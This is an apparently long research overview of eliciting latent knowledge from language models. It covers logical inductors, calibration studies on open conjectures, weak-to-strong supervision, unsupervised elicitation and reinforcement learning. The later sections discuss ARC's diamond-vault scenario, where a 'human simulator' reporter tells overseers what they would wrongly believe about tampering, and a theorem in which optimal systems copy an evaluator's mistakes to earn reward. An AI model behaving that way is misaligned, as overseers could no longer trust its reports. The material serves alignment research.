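Suppose the market always charges 20 cents for shares in statements such as "the nth digit of π is a 7", for digits that the theorem prover has not reached. A trader can sell a few each day and gain about 10 cents a share on average, keeping its stakes small enough to survive an unlucky start. Its profits grow without limit, so this market fails the test. If the price were always 5 cents, a trader could buy instead. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits, in which case a trader could use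 that method and the prices would have to reflect it.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists and that a computer can run it. Its prices have several properties.

- Each price settles down in the end. If one kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit the prices obey the ordinary rules of probability, including the one about implications. On any given day they may break them.
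- A statement that the axioms leave open, such as the continuum hypothesis, never settles at $0 or $1.
- If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem gets close to $1 by day n, even if its proof appears much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.
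- Today's price is close to the price that the reasoner expects on a later day, so it can't foresee in which direction more thinking will move it.

The standard is still theoretical. The known construction finds each day's list of prices by brute force, searching for one at which a growing collection of traders can't profit. For 30 statements priced in whole cents, there are about 10^60 possible lists. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their reasoner doesn't choose which questions to think about, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that is.

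The theory's guarantees apply only in the long run. The market would still qualify if its first billion days of prices were nonsense, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in that time. The theory therefore gives no assurance about the price of a particular conjecture on a particular day, which is usually what a person asking a model wants to know.

### Estimates from arguments short of proof

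Mathematicians can estimate particular quantities without a proof. One method is to treat two events as independent until someone finds a connection between them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study this method in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and believe it supports most open conjectures in number theory. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wants to estimate how AI systems will behave.

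Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random 100-digit number x is prime with probability about 1/230, and so is x + 2. If the two events were independent, both numbers would be prime about once in 53,000 tries. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, this and the other known connections raise the estimate by about 30%, to one in 40,000. Extended to ever larger numbers, the same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

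The method can go badly wrong. It also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two sources of doubt. The calculation allows for the possibility that chance produces unusually few twin primes in some range, but not for a connection that nobody has noticed yet. A probability of 1 from such an argument is much weaker than a proof.

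Christiano and colleagues would like a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, which it revises as people add arguments. A simple version would guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible. But suppose nobody can prove anything about two statements, A and B. Exactly one of four cases holds: both are true, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The proved limits on each case's probability are 0 and 1, so the program gives each case a probability of 1/2, and the four add up to 2 instead of 1. The researchers list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores ways to formalize a related requirement, that an estimator's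 errors should be unpredictable, but leaves the right definition open.

More recently the group has turned from conjectures to neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a failure that happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Measuring the failure rate by running the network on random inputs would take around 10^18 attempts. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can measure the chance of each one separately, with about three million attempts in all, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions really are independent. In a later overview, a researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding such structure in a network and using it in an estimate.

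### How good the guesses are

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% chance turn out true. This is hard to check for open conjectures because few of them get settled. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts its own success, which is easier to check.

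In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions, and to give a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on them for almost three weeks with web access. After problems that were already solved or had no clear meaning were removed, 87 remained.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
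|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have given a smaller average squared error. The forecasts were better at ranking problems, with a solved problem having a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Four of the nine solved problems were among the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof.

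The design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose problems where it rated its chances highly, and any such list will include many that it overrated. The evidence about ranking is also limited, because some of the nine solutions share an argument. A forecast of success also differs from a forecast of truth, since a model could be nearly sure that a conjecture is true and have no idea how to prove it.

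A published conjecture may well be false, even though a specialist believed it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Other runs of the same models accepted 84% of these results, but no experts checked them. Some counterexamples were cases that the conjecture was surely meant to exclude but didn't, such as a graph with a single point.

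Because most of the results were counterexamples, a model asked about a conjecture should separate the chance that the exact wording is true from the chance that the intended claim is. The majority doesn't mean that most conjectures are false, since a counterexample is often easier to find than a proof. In the last round, when a stronger model tried the remaining conjectures, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6.

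Calibration also assumes that the model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models of the time on claims whose truth was not settled and found that their probabilities broke basic rules of probability. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but that the usual ways of measuring them may not be accurate.

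### What elicitation can recover

A percentage from a model might repeat a published opinion, and experts' opinions differ widely. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams once put the chance that P = NP at 20%, and Lance Fortnow replied in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018) that this was nearly 20 points too high. One of his reasons was that the field had seen no major surprise since the early 1990s, an argument that has become weaker since the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A model that has stored either figure can recall it like any other fact.

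The percentage might also come from a calculation in the chain of thought, such as dividing a number by small primes. The prompt has then caused a small new computation, and a longer one could change the percentage. Or the model might have formed an estimate during a forward pass without reporting it, and elicitation could reveal it.

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. On a test that counts only correct answers, a model that guesses a digit of π at random earns a point one time in ten, while "I don't know" never does. A model may therefore answer "7" even if it accurately estimates that 7 has a 10% chance of being correct, and a user could get that estimate by asking for a probability.

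A model that gives each possible value of an uncalculated digit of π a 10% chance is well calibrated, but its user still has to calculate the digit to find out what it is. Certainty about one question can also leave a related one unanswered. The Miller–Rabin test shows in a fraction of a second that RSA-768 is composite, but finding its factors took a much longer computation with the number field sieve.

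## What elicitation can bring out

The proposals to supervise very capable models by eliciting their answers rest on an argument with four premises.

1. The training data determines the answer.
2. Training has already computed the answer, so the weights encode it or a forward pass produces it.
3. The model holds the answer in a form that prompting or fine-tuning can reach.
4. Labels from a weak supervisor, some of them wrong, are enough to pick the answer out from everything else the model could say.

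The table tests these premises on three questions for a model whose training text ends in 2024.

| Premise | Who formed the band Love and Money? | Where was the author of *The Master and Margarita* born? | Which polynomial map refutes the Jacobian conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data determines the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training has computed it | Yes | In two parts, the author and his birthplace | No |
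| Fine-tuning can reach it | Usually | Yes, by getting the model to write the author's name first | There is nothing to reach |
| Weak labels can pick it out | Yes, if they show that the task is to answer correctly | Yes, for the same reason | No |

The birthplace question is a borderline case, because the model may have learned the two facts in training without connecting them. But connecting them takes one extra step, writing the author's name first, and labels that reward correct answers will also reward that habit.

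Textbooks contained every definition needed to settle the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody found the counterexample until July 2026. Even a perfect label would not have elicited the counterexample from a 2024 model, because a model that learns that the conjecture is false still has to search for a map that disproves it.

### A weak model supervising a strong one

To test the argument, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a large one, in three steps.

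1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for some task. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, which stands for everything the large model knows about the task.

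The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 70%, the strong ceiling is 90% and the large model reaches 80% on the small model's labels, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A large model that copied the small model exactly, mistakes included, would also score 70% and have a PGR of zero.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest.

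| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A training term that rewards confidence, which raised the typical figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles, where the model names the best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | A chain of models, each supervising one slightly larger |
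| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student to predict the text of the conversations first, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The confidence term rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when that prediction differs from the label. This would hurt performance if the student's predictions were bad, so the term's success on the language benchmarks suggests that the large models' predictions there were already good.

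Further evidence is that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement. A large model can apparently represent the right answer more easily than a small model's particular mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also trained simple probes on the large model's internal activations. A probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on average, and full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on the weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, the probe scored 78%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made correct answers easier to read from the network, even though those labels contained mistakes.

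The chess results are less encouraging, because bigger students recovered a smaller share of the gap when the supervisor was held fixed. Chess is also the task closest to new computation, since solving a puzzle properly means looking several moves ahead. But the models named a move without writing out any analysis, so even the strong ceiling measures only what the network can work out without it. A PGR of 100% would mean that weak labels had brought out everything that correct labels could, but it would not show whether the model could find moves that take a longer search.

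### Pretraining leakage

The language benchmarks have a weakness that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The large model's pretraining data already contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks. One benchmark, for example, consists of simple science questions like those found throughout forums and textbooks. Weak labels then only have to indicate which part of the model's existing knowledge applies to the task.

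A superhuman answer would not be in the pretraining data, so the experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be. Leakage from the pretraining data probably helps prompting most. For the largest models, a prompt with five examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, and prompts work best on tasks that resemble the model's training data.

Another reason the experiments might overstate how well elicitation works is that future models will be very good at predicting what people say. A model trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict the human's answer, including any errors. The students in these experiments had no comparable practice at imitating small language models.

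To test whether leakage explained everything, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained on images with DINO, a method that needs no labels. These models still did much better than AlexNet, so weak-to-strong generalization does not require human-level answers in the pretraining data. The experiment still satisfies the premise that training has done the computing, because a network that has learned to represent images can sort cats from dogs in one pass, whereas it could not prove an open theorem that way.

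### Why the student can beat its teacher

If weak labels work by elicitation, they should fail on a model that has had little pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two open models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained each copy on preference labels from a smaller model. The earliest copies, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did no better than the smaller model. Later copies did better than it, and the improvement then levelled off.

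The best predictor was how well a simple probe could already read the right answer from the pretrained network. On one dataset, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in Pythia's results. Yao and colleagues tested only judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for mathematics or programming.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a theoretical account of what the labels add. It represents each input as a point in a space with d dimensions, and the task as one direction in that space. Pretraining has given the strong model a much smaller space of s dimensions that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The paper proves that about s^(3/2) labelled examples are then enough to find it, up to slowly growing factors, however large d is. For s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples.

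The size of the weak supervisor's errors limits the student's guarantee. The theory also assumes that the strong model starts with the relevant small space, which is what matters for open problems. It explains how weak labels pick out a feature that pretraining has nearly found, but not how the feature got there.

Elicitation might not explain all of a student's improvement, even on the ordinary benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70% because the two know different things. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on 88% of questions, because both would be wrong on only 12% (0.4 × 0.3). Some of the student's improvement could then come from knowledge that the teacher supplied. This is good for supervision, but it means that a high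 PGR doesn't prove the student already had every answer.

### The limits of refining weak labels

A supervisor can also ask the strong model to correct the weak model's labels before training on them. In this method, called label refinement, the strong model reads several of the weak model's examples and writes its own answers to the questions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its mathematical setting, both label refinement and training directly on the weak labels leave some error however much data there is.

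Their model assumes that a language model answers by inferring a hidden concept, roughly which task it faces. Suppose the weak examples are medical questions with mostly right answers. The strong model has to infer whether the task is to answer correctly or to answer as a second-year medical student would. The examples fit both concepts, so it keeps some weight on the wrong one, and the refined labels reflect a mixture of the two.

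Somerstep and colleagues describe another procedure that would converge on the right answers, but they consider it too idealised for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their result shows that better ways of using weak labels could exist. It assumes that the strong model can already answer well once it has identified the right concept.

### Elicitation without labels

If the supervisor adds so little, it might be possible to leave the supervisor out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method called internal coherence maximization, which fine-tunes a model on labels that the model chose itself. Given a set of unlabelled questions D, it looks for the labels that maximise

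U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model understands. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as correct, and α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D). Without the penalty for contradictions, the search can end up giving every example the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, often eight, and changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

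| Task | Accuracy with no outside labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% |

On the blog posts, human annotators managed only 60%, so the method brought out an ability that people lack. The model probably acquired this ability from pretraining on a large part of the web, which contains far more posts by people who mention their sex than any annotator has read. The ability is therefore probably stored statistical knowledge. The researchers could not rule out that the pretraining text included the test data, because the corpus is not public.

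The same method worked at a larger scale. The researchers trained a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant with rewards from the model's own labels and compared it with a version trained on Anthropic's production human labels. The two had similar average scores, but the one trained without human labels did worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that human labels are better in those subjects because answers are clearly right or wrong.

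*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses an invented person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun to show where its method fails. Given pairs of poems, exactly one of which contained the word "sun", the method did no better than guessing. The paper describes the concept as not "salient" to the model, meaning that the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. In this report's terms, the answer was undetermined, because no document describes this person's taste. There was nothing to elicit, and one sentence stating the preference would have helped more than any amount of searching for coherent labels.

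Elicitation can also fail when the model has the answer, because the method finds whatever rule is most salient to the model, which may not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods on political statements that could be labelled either by accuracy or by the side they favoured. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem also misled them. None of the methods worked reliably when the researchers added such distractions, made nearly all the training examples correct, or mixed in value judgements that have no correct answer.

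In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why coherence works. They argue that the missing supervision is already in the pretrained model, and prove that favouring labels the model finds jointly predictable gives the best worst-case guarantee among a family of similar methods, provided the model is a good approximation to whatever produces the true answers. Results in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) suggest how much this condition matters. When models answered survey questions as people from various countries would, coherent labels did as well on average as real survey data. They helped a great deal for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made the results for Brazil worse.

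Coherence isn't enough to determine which of the two answers to an open problem is correct. Before November 2026, mathematicians had derived hundreds of consequences of the Riemann hypothesis and many statements equivalent to it. One could have labeled all of them true, or labeled the hypothesis and its equivalents false, without contradicting any proven result, since a contradiction would have solved the problem. When a model labels them all true, it reflects the opinion of the mathematicians whose writing it was trained on.

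### An answer, or a skill that finds answers

Elicitation can still help with answers that nobody has computed, because it can bring out the skill needed to compute them. For example, a pretrained model may have read how to multiply on paper but immediately write a plausible number when asked for a product. A few hundred worked examples might get it to write out the steps, and it could then multiply two thirty-digit numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

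A skill may take very little effort to elicit but a great deal of computation to use. A one-sentence prompt is enough to get a current model to write a program for the number field sieve, but factoring RSA-260 with it would have taken a single 2005 processor about 33,000 years. GPT-6 Astra ran for hours or days on each Erdős problem it settled.

Burns and colleagues claim that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. This confuses being able to find an answer with having found it. For twenty lines of code, the model may well form a sound judgement as it reads. For a million lines, it may have every skill needed to find a hidden fault and still not have found it, because finding it means tracing how distant parts of the program interact. A supervisor who elicits the model's judgement after one reading gets an honest first impression,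 but the model has to do the search before it can give the answer.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Most recent progress in mathematical reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or gets it to use abilities it already had.

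*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. The paper measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem 1% of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%. Training that raises the success rate to 50% helps someone who asks once a great deal, but it helps someone who can ask 256 times and check the answers only a little.

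Across mathematics, programming and visual puzzles, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the pretrained models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. During one training run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

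Lucky guesses could produce the same curves, since a model that tries often enough will eventually guess a short numerical answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound throughout. In programming, where the code has to pass tests, guessing is almost impossible, and the curves looked alike. They also found that the pretrained model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

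Distillation, by contrast, trains a small model on long solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its pretrained version at every number of attempts, so it had learned something that sampling the pretrained model would not have brought out.

Some experiments support the view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities a model already has. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. One problem can't teach algebra, geometry and number theory, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

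Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues went further in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) and rewarded a larger model of the same family at random. Its score on the same 500 problems still rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 with correct rewards. But random rewards often failed to help models from other families, and Mingqi Wu and colleagues found a possible reason in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they showed a Qwen model the first 60% of each of the 500 problems, it completed the rest word for word about half the time, so random rewards may have brought out memories of the test. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards helped. When test problems leak into the pretraining data, later training can therefore look like elicitation, because part of the gain on that test comes from bringing out memorized answers.

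Other experiments found abilities that the starting model did not show. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Lifan Yuan and colleagues avoided leakage by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters. They taught a model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to do this and also handled longer chains than it had trained on. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have that effect.

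*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a reconciliation in which the range of problems a model can solve first shrinks and later grows during training. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

The distinction is harder to draw for long solutions. Suppose a pretrained model gets each step of a 50-step proof right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 98%, the model succeeds more than one time in three. One could say that training added nothing, since the pretrained model could already produce every step. With 200 steps, however, the pretrained model would succeed about once in 2 × 10^19 attempts and the trained one about once in 57. No one could ever sample that proof from the pretrained model, so it would be latent there only in the sense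 that a theorem is latent in the axioms.

Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion weights on problems with short answers. It is not known whether their finding holds for the models that have settled famous conjectures, because the developers of those models have not published a comparison with the pretrained versions.

### Telling eliciting from teaching

Sampling many times from the pretrained model is one way to tell whether further training has elicited an ability or taught it. If a correct solution turns up once in 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model is ten bits short of producing it reliably. But sampling is itself a search, so a success within 1,024 samples shows that a solution takes little computation to find, not that the model already had it.

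Counting the training examples is a quicker test, because a small dataset can't contain much information. A thousand yes-or-no labels carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is less than the text of this paragraph. If a model learns to judge legal contracts from them, it already had nearly all the knowledge it needed. The count is a crude measure, though, because a thousand long worked solutions can contain a lot of information.

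*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts bits instead of examples. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, without counting the model's weights, which the program can use. The program can contain training examples, small changes to the weights or a prompt, so the measure puts these kinds of elicitation on one scale. In tests of three open models on mathematics, translation and following instructions, 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough to reach strong scores on some tasks.

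They also compared the models at different stages of development. After pretraining, the models could reach good scores, but the best of these could require programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the later stages of training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. This suggests that later training has a large effect, and that much of this effect is to make abilities easier to reach.

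Like Kolmogorov complexity, the measure ignores computing time. A short program that checks every string of symbols in turn would eventually find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists, so the measure would give that proof a value of only a few kilobytes. The measure separates eliciting from teaching only if the program also has to finish in a reasonable time.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure what a particular model absorbs in a particular training run. Before the model trains on each label, they record how many bits the label costs to encode with the model's current prediction, which is the same as how much it surprises the model. They subtract the average surprise of a new example once training has finished, and add up the differences:

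EDL = Σ (surprise at label i before training on it − average surprise after training)

Two models start by guessing yes-or-no labels, with a loss of one bit per label, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss falls steadily over 20 examples, and it absorbs about 9 bits. The second takes 20,000 examples and absorbs about 9,000 bits. Their final scores are identical, but the first run looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. If the labels were random, neither model would improve, and each would absorb close to zero bits.

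This sum is also one of the ways Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity, and like epiplexity it depends on what the learner can compute. It can therefore differ from program length for the same training run. Google DeepMind's searchless chess network learned from moves evaluated by Stockfish, a program that fits easily on a phone. Because a short program could have supplied every label, the network's chess skill contains almost no information when measured by program length. But the labels would have surprised the untrained network for millions of examples, and it would have absorbed a great many bits from them, so by the surprise measure the skill had to be taught.

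## Answers that were never computed and answers that cannot be checked

A supervisor may be unable to get a reliable answer from a model because the model hasn't worked the answer out, or because it has but the supervisor can't tell whether its report is right. People often confuse these two problems because they have the same result, but each can occur without the other.

| | A supervisor can check the answer | A supervisor can't check the answer |
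|---|---|---|
| **The model has computed it** | A stored fact, such as who formed the band Love and Money | What the model represents about a person's private thoughts |
| **The model has not computed it** | An unproved theorem whose proof a computer could check | The effects of a new tax over fifty years |

Anyone can look up the band. A model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent that she is angry, because this helps it predict her words, but nobody can look inside her head to check. In 2025 a computer could have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no model had produced one. To forecast the tax's effects, a model would have to simulate fifty years of an economy, and the data may not even determine the answer. Nobody could check the forecast until long after the decision.

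Elicitation helps only with what the model has computed or can compute when asked, while a method of checking answers helps wherever they came from. Checking takes work, so whether an answer is checkable depends on the supervisor's tools. A person with a calculator can check a thirty-digit product, but checking 17 million lines of Lean requires a program.

### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

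The best-known example of an answer that a model has computed but nobody can check comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and mechanical devices, too complicated for any person to operate. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

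Suppose that under one sequence of actions a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, so people rate it highly. But the predictor must represent the photograph somewhere in its calculations, because if it had tracked only the theft, it would have predicted an empty pedestal. A predictor that missed both would get this video right by luck but fail on others, such as one where the photograph later slips.

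Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has computed and uses in its predictions but does not report. To extract this information, a developer could add a reporter, an extra network that takes the model's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developer would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

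Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Scene | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
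|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect photograph | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training can use the first three scenes, but it can't use the last one with a correct label, because the people who write the labels would also answer yes. Both reporters match every label on the first three, so training corrects neither. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the direct translator.

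### Trying to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues test training methods on paper. One person proposes a method, and another looks for any conceivable predictor with which the method would produce the human simulator.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows what he did, so he can correctly label scenes that the watchers would get wrong. A reporter that imitates the watchers would score worse on these scenes than the direct translator. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible from everything people understand would still score well, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no one knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, though explaining what a network has learned might take far more computation than training the network did.

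Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. This is meant to favour the direct translator, which needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor tracks individual atoms, the mapping for "diamond" could be more complicated than the model of a person. Penalising slow reporters fails for a similar reason. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation, but finding the answer in an enormous predictor could take longer than imitating a person's reasoning about an easy scene.

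The team found no method that survived every counterexample. This standard is demanding, since a method is rejected if it fails for a single imaginary predictor. Real predictors might be easier to work with. Christiano put the chance that some method meets the standard at perhaps 50%.

If the researchers had to supervise a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and reject an action if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will probably repeat what a person would believe, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it.

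### What an honest reporter can't report

Even a method that always produced the direct translator would reveal only what the predictor had computed. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that a model has it. One sign that a model knows a given fact is that some feature of its computation tracks that fact, which improves its predictions.

Unlike the photograph in front of the lens, the factors of RSA-2048 do not meet this test. Nobody has published them, so having them would not help a model predict its training text, and training does not push the model to find them. The same is true of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as long as nobody has written one.

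The goal also rules out long searches, because the honest model must run in about the same time as the original. It succeeds if it never gives an answer that it clearly "knows" to be worse than another. A model that has not computed the factors can therefore answer "I don't know" when asked for them and still succeed.

If the thief in the vault held up a note encrypted with a good cipher, inferring the original text would take far more computation than the predictor has, so the direct translator would have no text to translate. Christiano and colleagues mention encryption for a different reason. They use it as an example of where a question is too hard to help training tell the two reporters apart, because both might fail to answer it.

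An honest reporter also repeats the predictor's mistakes. If the photograph misled the predictor as well as the people, the direct translator would report that the diamond was safe.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 Christiano had drawn a broader distinction, between accessible and inaccessible information. Accessible information is the smallest collection that is closed under two rules:

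- **Checking.** If a person can check a claim using information that is already accessible, the claim is accessible.
- **Transfer.** If the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides some further information, that is accessible too.

A weather model illustrates transfer. Anyone can check a one-day forecast the next day. If the simplest model that accurately forecasts one day ahead is a simulation of the atmosphere, a developer can run the same simulation for longer to forecast next week's weather. Christiano was unsure how far this transfer extends and whether long-range predictions in general are accessible.

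What Alice will say is accessible because people can check it, but what she is thinking probably isn't accessible by either rule. Nobody can check it, and the simplest model of her speech would not also describe her thoughts in plain English, because that takes extra machinery for turning its internal numbers into words. Similarly, the balance on a bank statement is accessible, but whether the money is there may not be.

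This definition concerns whether training can reward right answers, so an answer can be accessible before anyone has found it. A proof of an open conjecture is accessible because a computer can check it. Alice's thoughts may be inaccessible even if a model has already computed a good guess at them. Weak-to-strong generalization, if it works, makes answers that the supervisor cannot check accessible by transfer.

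Christiano worried about inaccessible information because people who can't use it may lose out to systems that can. He compared these people to a company that makes every decision by testing which option does better on an easily measured quantity. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers.

### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

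The vault argument relies on imagined predictors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a theorem. The paper models the world as variables that influence one another, some of which the developers can observe. In its example, an AI system reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Nobody measured sunshine, so the developers can't base a reward on it.

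Here, a truthful answer is true, while an honest answer gives the value that the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time may honestly repeat one of their wrong calls. If a system has enough information to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use it, its honest answers are also true, so rewarding truth would reward honesty. However, the evaluator who gives the reward can be wrong.

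In one theorem, the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the system can learn to predict them. Every system that performs optimally under all conditions then gives the answers the evaluator would accept, because copying the mistakes earns more reward.

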